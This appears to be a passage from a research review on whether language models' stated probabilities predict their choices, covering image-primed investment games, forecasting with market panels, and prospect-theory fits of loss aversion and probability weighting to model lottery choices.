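The size of the problem for the best models is unknown. Smolin and Wilder didn't run the branching experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra, and the share of the variance that comes from the reasoning doesn't show how large the variance is. That share could be half even if the answers never differed by more than two points. The strongest models' beliefs can't have changed very much between separate conversations, or their decisions would have been harder to predict.

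The difficulty of the question probably matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while they were reasoning and made them answer at once. On a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from early on, long before the written reasoning revealed the answer. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, early answers matched the final ones at close to chance, and matched more often as the model reasoned. These were multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, but a decision about a borderline patient is more like the hard ones. A model may therefore be most likely to decide differently in two conversations when the case is close to a decision threshold.

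Reasoning can also shift beliefs in a predictable direction. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way the next piece of reasoning will move its estimate, since it could simply make the change now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and other models that are now old. They fitted the equation

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

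and found a positive M in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. High estimates tended to rise compared with low ones. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning, so an estimate that started 40 points higher would gain about 1.5 points on the lower one at each step.

He and colleagues call this entrenchment. But they had another model judge each belief from the text, and a model that has already settled on an answer may still sound undecided at first. Its M would then be positive even if its belief never changed. Boppana and colleagues found this kind of delay between settling on an answer and showing it in the text on easy questions. Either way, a probability stated after long reasoning will tend to be more extreme than one stated immediately, so experimenters should let the model reason for about as long before it states a probability as before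 it chooses.

Wilder asks in *Do LLMs have beliefs* whether a belief belongs to the model itself, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with an entire conversation. The branching results suggest that the first and last of these views are each partly right. Answers that followed one passage of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but not as well as answers that shared a passage.

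### Does predicting a choice show that a model believes anything?

Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Wilder argues that to count as having beliefs, a system must be predictable and its behavior must also make sense for a roughly rational agent, since plenty of predictable systems believe nothing. Without the rationality standard, a strange enough set of beliefs and desires could explain any behavior.

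The test with an unseen wording comes closest to meeting this standard. The model switches at about 10% when the bet wins 9 points and at about 33% when it wins 2, so it has to combine something like a probability with the payoffs. A general sense of alarm about a patient could make a model more willing both to state a high probability and to recommend screening, but it wouldn't explain why the switch point changes with the payoffs.

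An older objection is that language models offer too little behavior to judge. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* contrasts them with people, whose beliefs also show in their actions, such as how they invest their money. The 13 decisions are also text, answering hypothetical questions. Smolin and Wilder call for tests beyond single decisions. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) looks for evidence inside the model instead. In large models, internal activity strongly distinguished true statements from false ones, and changing that activity reliably changed what the models did next. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider such methods too fragile to settle the matter and want to base claims about belief on behavior.

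It's also unclear how much of this doubt is specific to machines. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models, and the speaker replies that people's beliefs aren't clearly consistent either.

The word hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a model will choose, as long as the predictions are good. It matters more if good predictions lead people to trust the model's explanations. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The options might be two drugs rated on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. A formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted about 80% of its new ones. The attribute the model named was the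 most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time, and some of those matches must have been luck, because often only one or two attributes favored the chosen drug.

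## Investment choices after irrelevant images and invented market data

Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions from its stated probability, but their prompts contained only material about the case. People who ask a chatbot for advice often include irrelevant material. Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of such material, using unrelated photographs in one and market figures from the wrong date in the other. In both, the models' choices changed much more than their stated probabilities.

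### A photograph before each investment

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight models choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and smaller versions of each. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The models were told that the two types were equally likely, but not which one they had. Each model played 100 blocks of six trials, and the stock's type stayed the same within each block.

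Every trial starts with an image, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team. Ten volunteers had rated how positive each of the 691 images was, from −2 to +2. The model is told that the images have no connection to the investment. It describes the memories the image brings to mind, then replies with one word, "stock" or "bond". It then sees what the stock paid, whichever asset it chose, and states the probability that the stock is good.

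Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. After k gains in n trials, it is

P(good) = 1/(1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

Each gain triples the odds that the stock is good, and each loss divides them by three. After two gains and one loss, the probability that the stock is good is 75%, and a third gain raises it to 90%.

If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock gains with probability 0.25 + 0.5p and has an expected payoff of 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. When gains outnumber losses by one, p is 75% and the stock's expected payoff is $2.50, so a model maximizing its expected payoff should buy the stock only when gains lead by at least two. Buying the stock gives the model no extra information, because it is shown the stock's payoff either way.

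The models estimated the probabilities well. Their estimates averaged 49%, against a correct average of 50%, and followed the correct figure closely from trial to trial. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups from most negative to most positive. Moving up one group made the models 1.68 percentage points more likely to buy the stock, but raised the probability they stated by only 0.03 points, an effect that could easily be zero.

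Zheng gets the paper's main result, an effect of 16.8 points, by multiplying 1.68 by ten. But the first and tenth groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. In the raw averages, the share of stock purchases rose from just under 40% after the most negative images to about 52% after the most positive.

The average also combines very different results from older and newer models. The effect was 2.44 points per group for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but only about 0.3 for the GPT-5.4 models, or roughly 24 points versus 3 over ten groups.

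### Too many purchases even without images

An investor who used Bayes' rule and the 80% threshold would buy the stock in about 21% of trials, but the models bought it in 46%. When Zheng removed the images, a large gap between the models' choices and their stated probabilities remained. Telling the models to base their choices only on their stated probabilities didn't eliminate the gap either.

The models may have bought the stock whenever it seemed more likely to be good than bad, without considering the $3 they gave up. With correct probabilities, that rule would lead them to buy in about 37% of trials. In another 26%, including the first trial of every block, the stock is equally likely to be good or bad, so buying in some of those trials could produce the 46%. Whatever the cause, negative images made the models buy less, which brought their choices closer to what their stated probabilities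 implied.

The timing of the questions may make the model's beliefs look steadier than they were. Zheng compares each choice with the probability the model stated at the end of the previous trial, before it saw the current image. Because the images came in random order, that probability couldn't have depended on the current image. The model stated its next probability only after seeing the stock's latest payoff, which was much better evidence about the stock than any image.

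Zheng also ran a version that asked for the probability right after the image and before the choice. The image had a small but statistically significant effect on the stated probability, but choices still moved much more than the stated probabilities could justify. This is the study's best evidence that images affected choices far more than beliefs.

Zheng's slides for a May 2026 talk illustrate the gap with a model that chose the bond after a negative image and put the chance that the stock was good at 80%. This is a poor example, because the two assets have the same expected payoff at 80%.

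### Do the recalled memories drive the choice?

Zheng proposes that the image prompts the model to retrieve related events, which then influence how it acts on its belief. When shown a picture of two basketball stars crying, for instance, a model recalled the Lakers losing a championship and then chose the bond.

To test this, Zheng compared trials that used the same image. The model bought the stock more often when the memories it had written were more positive, so something besides the picture seems to matter. The relationship was clear for positive images, but for negative ones it was too weak to distinguish from zero. It is also only a correlation, and because the written memories stay in the conversation, the model could be reacting to their cheerful wording without retrieving anything further. Allen Huang, in a conference discussion of the paper, suggested showing the image without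 asking for memories, which would help test this.

Zheng also changed what a model could retrieve by training four copies of GPT-4o mini on fictional text. One copy learned from thousands of positive financial news items and another from thousands of negative ones. The other two learned from restaurant reviews, one from positive reviews and one from negative. All four then played the same investment game, with short texts in place of the images. The copy trained on positive news bought the stock 59% of the time, against 34% for the copy trained on negative news. The copy trained on positive restaurant reviews bought it 51% of the time, against 42% for the copy trained on negative reviews.

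Surprisingly, restaurant reviews affected the model's investments. But positive reviews also raised its stated probabilities, so this isn't a clear example of choices changing while beliefs stay the same. Training on thousands of texts is also a much bigger intervention than putting one photograph in a prompt.

### More market data, more forecasts

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 40 questions with different amounts of data. In each question, a client wants to know whether a price will be higher in ten trading days. The model can make a prediction and give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can reliably predict the outcome.

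| Data in the prompt | Responses that made a call |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
| Full panel, with trend, volatility and volume indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 points in the first condition to 7.7 points with the full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the panel affects the decision to act but barely affects belief.

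That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as acting. By Aggarwal's definition, a model that tells the client "52%" has made a call, although this is hardly different from saying that nobody knows. If a call must be at least 15 points from 50%, the 54.0% falls to 7.5%. Even if no model made such a call without data, the panel can then have added at most 7.5 percentage points.

The evidence about belief is also weak, because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model made a call. The 4.7-point average therefore comes from about 31 responses and the 7.7-point average from 257, mostly for different combinations of model and question. We don't know what probabilities the models would have given when they made no call. In a smaller experiment on cryptocurrency prices, Aggarwal also asked seven models to rate their predictive edge. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven,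 the call rate rose from 0% to 50% and the average rating from 2.0 to 14.1, so at least one stated belief changed along with the choices.

The prompt gave no payoffs, so we also can't tell whether a call contradicts the model's probability. A model that is 57.7% sure of the direction should make the call if a wrong call loses as much as a correct one earns, as in the coding contracts, but it would need to be more than 75% sure if a wrong call lost three times as much as a correct one earned.

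However, the models' forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250. When models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35% of the time. The models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so a few trend reversals among the 40 prices could account for much of the poor accuracy.

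The prompt's wording mattered as much as the data. Telling the models to first judge whether the answer was knowable cut calls from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut them only to 47.6%. Aggarwal found in pilot runs that phrases such as "50 = coin flip" suppressed the effect, and left them out of the main prompt.

### Real and invented panels

Aggarwal then tested whether the figures had to be true, using 24 price questions and 12 models. The invented panels contained the same asset's figures from a different date, adjusted to agree with each other. Models made a call 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with a wholly invented one and 24.5% in the baseline. According to the paper's methods, the baseline already included the price, its seven-day change and two indicators, so the comparison shows the effect of a fuller panel, although Aggarwal describes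 the baseline as having no panel.

Aggarwal takes the result to mean that models respond to an authoritative appearance rather than to information. But the models had no way to tell which panels were false, and a model that believed moving averages help predict prices would also have treated true and false panels alike. The content did have some effect, since the models rarely made a call when the panel belonged to a different asset.

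Three Claude models account for about three quarters of the average increase. They made a call 1.4% of the time at baseline and 40.3% of the time with either kind of full panel. Both OpenAI models and Gemma made calls nearly every time regardless of the data. Four others never made one, although most responses from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, were unreadable.

Even this pattern depends on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a call on 45.8% of the real panels here, but on none of 72 questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 made a call on only 12.5% of the real panels, but on 86.1% of those questions.

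### What a check of the probabilities would miss

Someone who checked only the probabilities in Zheng's main experiment would conclude that the models understood the stock very well, and would not learn that a photograph had changed the advice. In Aggarwal's experiment, the average stated probability with a full panel was 49.1%, and 50.6% of the prices rose, so someone comparing only those two figures would see nothing wrong. A closer check of the probabilities would show that the forecasts were poor, but not that the panel had made the models eight times as likely to give one, because there is no probability to check when a model declines.

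To find either effect, an auditor has to give the model the same decision with and without the extra material and compare its choices.

### A changed taste for risk, or an ignored belief?

Huang (2026), in *Discussion of: When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, gives three possible reasons for the gap Zheng found. The stated probability may not be the belief behind the choice, the image may change the model's risk preferences, or the choice may not depend on a belief at all. In *Memory and Generative AI*, an earlier version of Zheng's paper, Zheng (2025) concluded that images mainly changed risk preferences. The 2026 version argues instead that they distort the step from belief to choice. The image experiment can't show which explanation is right because the payoffs were always the same.

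The models' choices partly followed their stated beliefs. When the stated probability was 10 percentage points higher, the models were about 10 points more likely to buy the stock on the next trial. But an image could sometimes override the belief.

A better experiment would show the image, put the stock's odds in the prompt and vary them all the way to certainty. It would also ask for a probability right after the image in some separate games where the model has to learn the odds. The possible explanations predict different results:

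| What the image changes | Stated probability | Choice when the prompt gives the odds | Choice between a stock sure to pay $10 and a bond sure to pay $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the stock | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Taste for risk | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Attraction to the stock, whatever its odds | Stays the same | Changes | Can change |

The existing evidence is mixed. Images still had an effect of about 1.4 points per group when the stock was probably bad. In those cases, the correct probability that the stock was good was at most 25% when the model chose, so buying it meant an expected loss of at least $2.50 instead of a sure gain of $3. Only a strong taste for risk would make buying attractive, which suggests that the image sometimes led the model to choose against its belief.

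On the other hand, the copies of GPT-4o mini trained on positive text took more risk even in gambles with known odds, where they had no probabilities to learn. This is consistent with a change in their risk preferences. But Zheng ran those gambles only on the specially trained copies, without showing them images or texts first.

Aggarwal's experiment would need to state a penalty for wrong calls, vary it across several levels, and collect a probability from every model, including those that decline. As the penalty rises, a model that uses its probabilities should drop its least confident calls first, regardless of its risk tolerance. A model that ignores them need not drop a 55% call before a 90% one.

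## Lotteries with given odds, and whether prospect theory fits

Models had to learn the odds in Zheng's stock game, but in the lotteries discussed here the prompt states them. Prospect theory began as a description of how people choose between lotteries with known odds, and several groups have fitted its formulas to language models' choices. The groups disagree about how loss-averse models are and whether newer models choose more like people or less.

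### Why people refuse a good coin flip

Prospect theory treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what the chooser already has. A value function turns the amount x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for a loss

If α is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. Loss aversion is λ, so at λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. A weighting function then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

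w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The weight equals the probability when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, rare outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used people's choices to estimate α at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these estimates, a 1% chance of winning gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 90% chance gets 71%.

Now offer someone a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. It gains $25 on average. Under the 1992 estimates, the $150 has a value of 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, while the $100 loss has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454:

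0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −24

Refusing is worth zero, so the person refuses. If λ is 1 and everything else stays the same, the loss has a value of only −57.5:

0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 57.5 ≈ +8

This person takes the bet. If anyone could reliably measure a language model's λ, users could therefore learn a lot about which gambles the model will accept.

### Three pairs of lotteries

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models a choice between the two options in each row:

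| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

They repeated each pair with losses in place of gains, switched the order of the options, and asked every question ten times. They also gave the lotteries to 360 people in the United States. As a second benchmark they used "economicus", an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff.

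The newest of the 20 models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which is still current. Six of the 20 were intermediate training checkpoints from the open Olmo 3 family, and the other 14 were finished models.

The researchers recorded how often each model picked a given option in each version of a question, then correlated those rates between models. The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with economicus, while the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. The split remained after small changes to the wording of the prompt.

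The conversational models didn't choose like people, though. The highest correlation between people and any of the seven leading models was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching the order of the options changed the conversational models' choices much more than people's, as did switching from gains to losses. These models therefore differ from economicus in good part because they choose inconsistently.

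People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with economicus, probably because the researchers picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Three pairs are also very few. In the top row, the two options differ by about 1% in expected value, so a chooser that treats them as a tie loses almost no expected value but still counts as a poor match for economicus.

### Odds learned from past outcomes

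People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. To test whether models do too, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call any difference in the model's choices a description-history gap, because the model read the payoffs rather than drawing them itself.

When shown a history, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed their choices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. The conversational models chose much less like economicus and more like people. Most of the open models also changed sharply, including those trained to reason. People, by contrast, chose more like economicus when they saw a history.

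Choosing from a history of payoffs takes more work than choosing from stated probabilities, because the model has to count and average the payoffs before it can compare the options. The lists were far too short to strain the models' memory, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

Short histories can also mislead a rational reader. Twenty draws are too few to distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% chance. About 9% of the time, 20 draws from the 80% chance of 5,000 will average less than 3,500, so anyone who goes by the list should take the certain 3,500. Choices based on a history should therefore be judged by the average of the payoffs shown, even when the underlying odds favor a different option.

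### Does mathematical training explain the split?

Each of these lotteries is a short arithmetic problem. A model that works out 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 before answering can compare the gamble's expected value with 3,500. A conversational model that replies only "A" or "B" answers without writing out the calculation.

Ge and colleagues think the key difference between the models is training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from pairs of open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, or the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B. In each pair, the version trained to reason chose more like Homo economicus. The Olmo checkpoints suggest that the change happens early in fine-tuning. When the odds were stated, the reasoning version was almost perfectly consistent after the first stage, which used worked examples, and later stages added little.

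But Olmo's 7B Instruct model complicates this explanation, because its training started from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage. It had already been trained to reason, and further training turned it into a conversational model that chose less consistently. The later training may have overwritten the skill, or the model may have kept the skill but stopped using it before answering. Sun and colleagues' results favor the second possibility, since GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors with given probabilities when it reasoned first, without any change in training.

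Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to economicus, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus the explanation, so a model could easily choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues didn't test the opposite order, which would show whether conversational models can do the arithmetic when they write it out before choosing.

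### Estimates of loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg collected the most recent choices in June 2026. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), they had nine models choose between 50/50 gambles and sure amounts, with stakes from 20 pence to £12. Prospect theory fitted the choices best for eight of the nine. No formula fitted the choices of Llama 4 Maverick, which rarely gambled whatever the odds.

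The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. A chooser with no other distortions accepts a coin flip between winning $150 and losing $100 whenever λ is below 1.5, so they would take the bet at nearly every value in that range but reject it under the 1992 estimates.

Prospect theory fits well partly because of how the models handled ties. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models took at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and at most 10% of those with a lower one. When the two options were worth the same, most models preferred the sure amount. This preference doesn't lower the expected payoff, but a formula based only on expected value predicts that models will choose each option half the time in a tie, so prospect theory describes their choices better. Every gamble was 50/50, so the data can't show whether models overweight rare events.

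Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. These ratings are a kind of stated payoff, and they don't match the models' choices. When models rated each outcome in a separate conversation, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. By those ratings, a coin flip between winning £6 and losing £12 would feel good on average, although it loses £3 on average. Gemini's actual choices mostly followed the amounts of money rather than its ratings.

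When two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. So a user who asks a model how bad a single loss would be may learn little about the risks the model will take.

Other studies give very different values of λ:

| Source | Choosers | Task | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | People | Lotteries with stated odds | 2.25 |
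| Marks and Vollberg | Nine models | 50/50 gambles against sure amounts | 0.88 to 1.59 |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven models | 35 lottery pairs, without calculating expected values | 0.01 to 4.00 |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gambles against sure amounts | 1.54, or 0.80 with a named persona |
| Li and colleagues | Five models | Four card decks, learned by trial | 0.72 to 1.87 |
| Li and colleagues | People | The same card decks | Mean 1.10, median 0.59 |

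The widest range comes from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the quiz with penalties. They took 35 lottery pairs from a 2010 study in Vietnam and gave each pair to every model 256 times. To imitate quick human answers, they switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. These instructions rule out the step that probably made the reasoning models rational in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

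Wang and colleagues counted a fit as reliable if it predicted choice rates to within 20 percentage points on average and beat random guessing by a set margin. The fits for five of the seven models met both criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely, but that loss aversion remains unstable.

The instability is clear, but the effect of model size is less so. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter model improved most over guessing, but the 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion model. The 7-billion model also had the lowest prediction error of all seven models, at about 5 points, but its λ was 0.01, which taken literally means that losses have almost no weight in its choices.

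Estimates also vary for a single model. Wang and colleagues put λ at 1.21 for Qwen2.5 32B. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports 1.54 for a compressed version of the same model, but 0.80 when the prompt gave the player a name, either Joseph or Kelly. A name probably didn't turn a loss-averse model into one that prefers risking losses. Both personas produced exactly the same round figures for all three loss parameters (0.80, 0.60 and 0.70), which look more like the limits of the parameter search than measurements.

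### Words in place of numbers

People seldom give odds as percentages, so Wang and colleagues also tested words such as "likely" and "doubtful". They first estimated what percentage each word corresponded to for each model. To do this for "likely", they had the model choose between a percentage chance of winning a prize and a "likely" chance of winning the same prize. They took the percentage at which the model picked each option half the time as its value for "likely". All the models ranked the words in much the same order, but their percentages for each word differed.

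The researchers then replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with the nearest words. For most models, the risk preference parameter stayed fairly stable, but λ and the probability weighting shifted, especially in small models. With the words, the fit's prediction error rose for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell for the 14-billion one.

Part of the shift may come from the method. The probabilities in a lottery have to add up to 100%, but a model's figures for two words usually don't, so the researchers rescale them. If "likely" means 80% to a model and "unlikely" means 25%, the analysis uses 76% and 24%, slightly different from the model's own figures. Still, anyone who has tested an agent's attitude to risk with percentages should test it again with words if users will describe their odds that way.

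### "Probability distortion" in models that pick the likelier color

Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (June 2025) that five models distorted probabilities much more than people do. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In their task, one of ten boxes hides a coin. Some boxes are red and the rest are blue. The player sees how many there are of each, guesses the color of the box with the coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of its points at even odds. If r is the share of red boxes, and the player has no liking for either color, the fitted formula is

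P(red) = r^α / [r^α + (1 − r)^α]

Here α measures distortion, where 1 means no distortion and 5 is the maximum allowed. People averaged 2.9, and the models averaged between 4.3 and 5.0. With six red boxes out of ten, an α of 5 turns 60% into 88%. In prospect theory, people do the opposite and give likely outcomes too little weight.

But the formula uses P(red) both for how likely the player thinks red is to win and for how often the player picks red. With six red boxes, the best guess is always red. All five models nearly always guessed the majority color, and the formula can only fit that with a very high α. It can't distinguish a model that estimates the chance of red at 88% from one that correctly estimates it at 60% and picks red because it is more likely to win. Estimates of α so close to the maximum of 5 suggest that the "distortion" mostly reflects correct guessing.

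A player who wants the highest expected score should bet 95% of their points every time. One with logarithmic utility should bet about 20% with six boxes of the majority color and 80% with nine. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, close to the expected-value rule. GPT-4o generally bet less than half of its points and barely raised its bets as the odds improved, which fits neither rule. People started low and bet much more when the odds were good.

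The same paper shows how much λ depends on the task. In the card game, where players learned the payoffs by trial and error, Li and colleagues found that four of the five models were more loss-averse than people. But the people in that experiment had a median λ of only 0.59, far below the 1992 estimate of 2.25.

### The opposite finding about newer models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report findings in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that seem to contradict Ge and colleagues. They asked 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Newer and larger models were more rational on the ten questions about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. Newer and larger models were less rational on the other six questions, which were about preferences. On these preference questions, the large newer models gave rational answers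 23 percentage points less often than older models and typical human answers 27 points more often.

The table shows how often the four largest models gave the typical human answer to each preference question.

| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
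| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging a choice apart from the rest of one's money | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience about waits that start now | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Only the top three rows concern prospect theory, and no model showed all three tendencies, so "more human-like" in this study doesn't mean that the models followed prospect theory as a whole.

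The choice of models explains much of the conflict. Bini and colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2024, none of them reasoning models, so their result describes how conversational models changed as they grew. Ge and colleagues found a compatible pattern among the open models in their sample, where larger models tended to resemble both people and homo economicus more than smaller ones did. The large shift toward expected payoff came with reasoning, so Bini and colleagues couldn't observe it.

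The comparison by size is also shaky for OpenAI's models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although it came out later and scored higher on the general knowledge test they cite.

The tasks also differ in what they count as rational. The question on diminishing sensitivity offers the same final sums once as gains and once as losses, and in both versions the gamble and the sure amount have equal expected values. Economicus would be indifferent between them, so it could give the typical human answer without lowering its expected payoff. Bini and colleagues count only the sure amount as rational in both versions, because they assume a risk-averse chooser. A model could maximize expected payoff in every lottery of Ge and colleagues and still give the typical human answer to this question.

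Prompts probably matter as well. Bini and colleagues used the original questions almost word for word, and these appear in many textbooks along with the usual human answers. A larger model is more likely to have learned them. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers to avoid this. Bini and colleagues also asked which option the model preferred, whereas Li and colleagues told their models to maximize points. The answer form Bini and colleagues used put the choice first, followed by an explanation of fewer than 50 words, so a conversational model could not work through a calculation before choosing. Models that described their own reasoning as analytical gave rational answers to the preference questions about 40 percentage points more often, though they gave this description only after choosing.

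Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more like people's. Ge and colleagues' results on Olmo checkpoints don't support this, because training on preferred answers had no systematic effect on the fitted parameters. But they tested only one family of models, on three pairs of lotteries. A better test would give the same checkpoints Bini and colleagues' questions with new numbers.

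### Instructions that were meant to help

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the answers by changing the prompt. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers on preference questions by about 4 points.

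On the three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor instruction brought no improvement. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by 29 points and raised typical human answers by about 20.

Bini and colleagues attribute the failures to information overload, but their instructions had other problems that could explain them. The four steps require a concave utility function but don't give one, so the model can't finish the calculation. The model is also asked to show its working, which would hardly fit in a 50-word explanation that follows the choice. The summary lists risk aversion over gains among the human mistakes, but the diminishing-sensitivity question is scored with the sure gain as the rational choice, so a model that followed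 this warning could lose marks.

These corrections also predate reasoning models. Today, someone who wants an agent to maximize expected payoff would do better to tell it to do so and let it reason before it chooses.

### Why a good fit isn't human psychology

Expected value is a special case of prospect theory, with α, λ and γ all equal to 1. So prospect theory can never fit a set of choices worse than expected value does, before any penalty for its extra parameters. It will usually fit a little better, because those parameters can capture small habits, such as taking the sure amount when both options have the same expected value.

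Very different parameters can also describe the same choices. Ge and colleagues fitted GPT-5.1 with a value exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, which look quite human. They fitted the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B with 1.33 and 1.16, which imply growing sensitivity to money and too little weight on rare events. Both fits were almost perfect. Working through the three pairs of lotteries shows that either set of parameters favors the option with the higher expected value every time, so the two models could make practically the same rational choices and still get opposite psychological profiles. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's exponent ran from 1.28 to 1.35, which doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87.

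Each history had a different list of payoffs, so the researchers had many more distinct choices to analyze. For these choices, GPT-5.1's exponent was 1.01 and its γ was 0.99, both with narrow intervals. Both are close to 1, the value each would have for a chooser that simply compares averages.

Parameters estimated from people's choices are just as sensitive to the formula. With a standard version of prospect theory, the estimated exponent for Ge and colleagues' human participants was 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. With a version that lets people choose more randomly about losses than about gains, the estimate from the same answers was 0.87. The researchers prefer the second version but warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

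If a model had something like human loss aversion, a λ estimated from one set of lotteries should predict its choices in another set with different stakes, odds and wording. The estimates for Qwen2.5 32B were 0.80, 1.21 and 1.54, which gives little reason to expect this. Smolin and Wilder's test is worth copying because they predicted choices under a wording they had not used in the fit. Until someone does the same for prospect theory, a user who needs to know which risks an agent will take should test it on gambles like the ones it will face.

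## The same odds described as gains or as losses

If people choose as prospect theory describes, wording that moves their reference point can change their choice even when every outcome stays the same. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read the first version below, and another group of 155 read the second.

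| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Losses | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the two sure programs are the same. Both gambles have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. All four options save 200 people on average, but the wording changed the share choosing the sure program by 50 percentage points.

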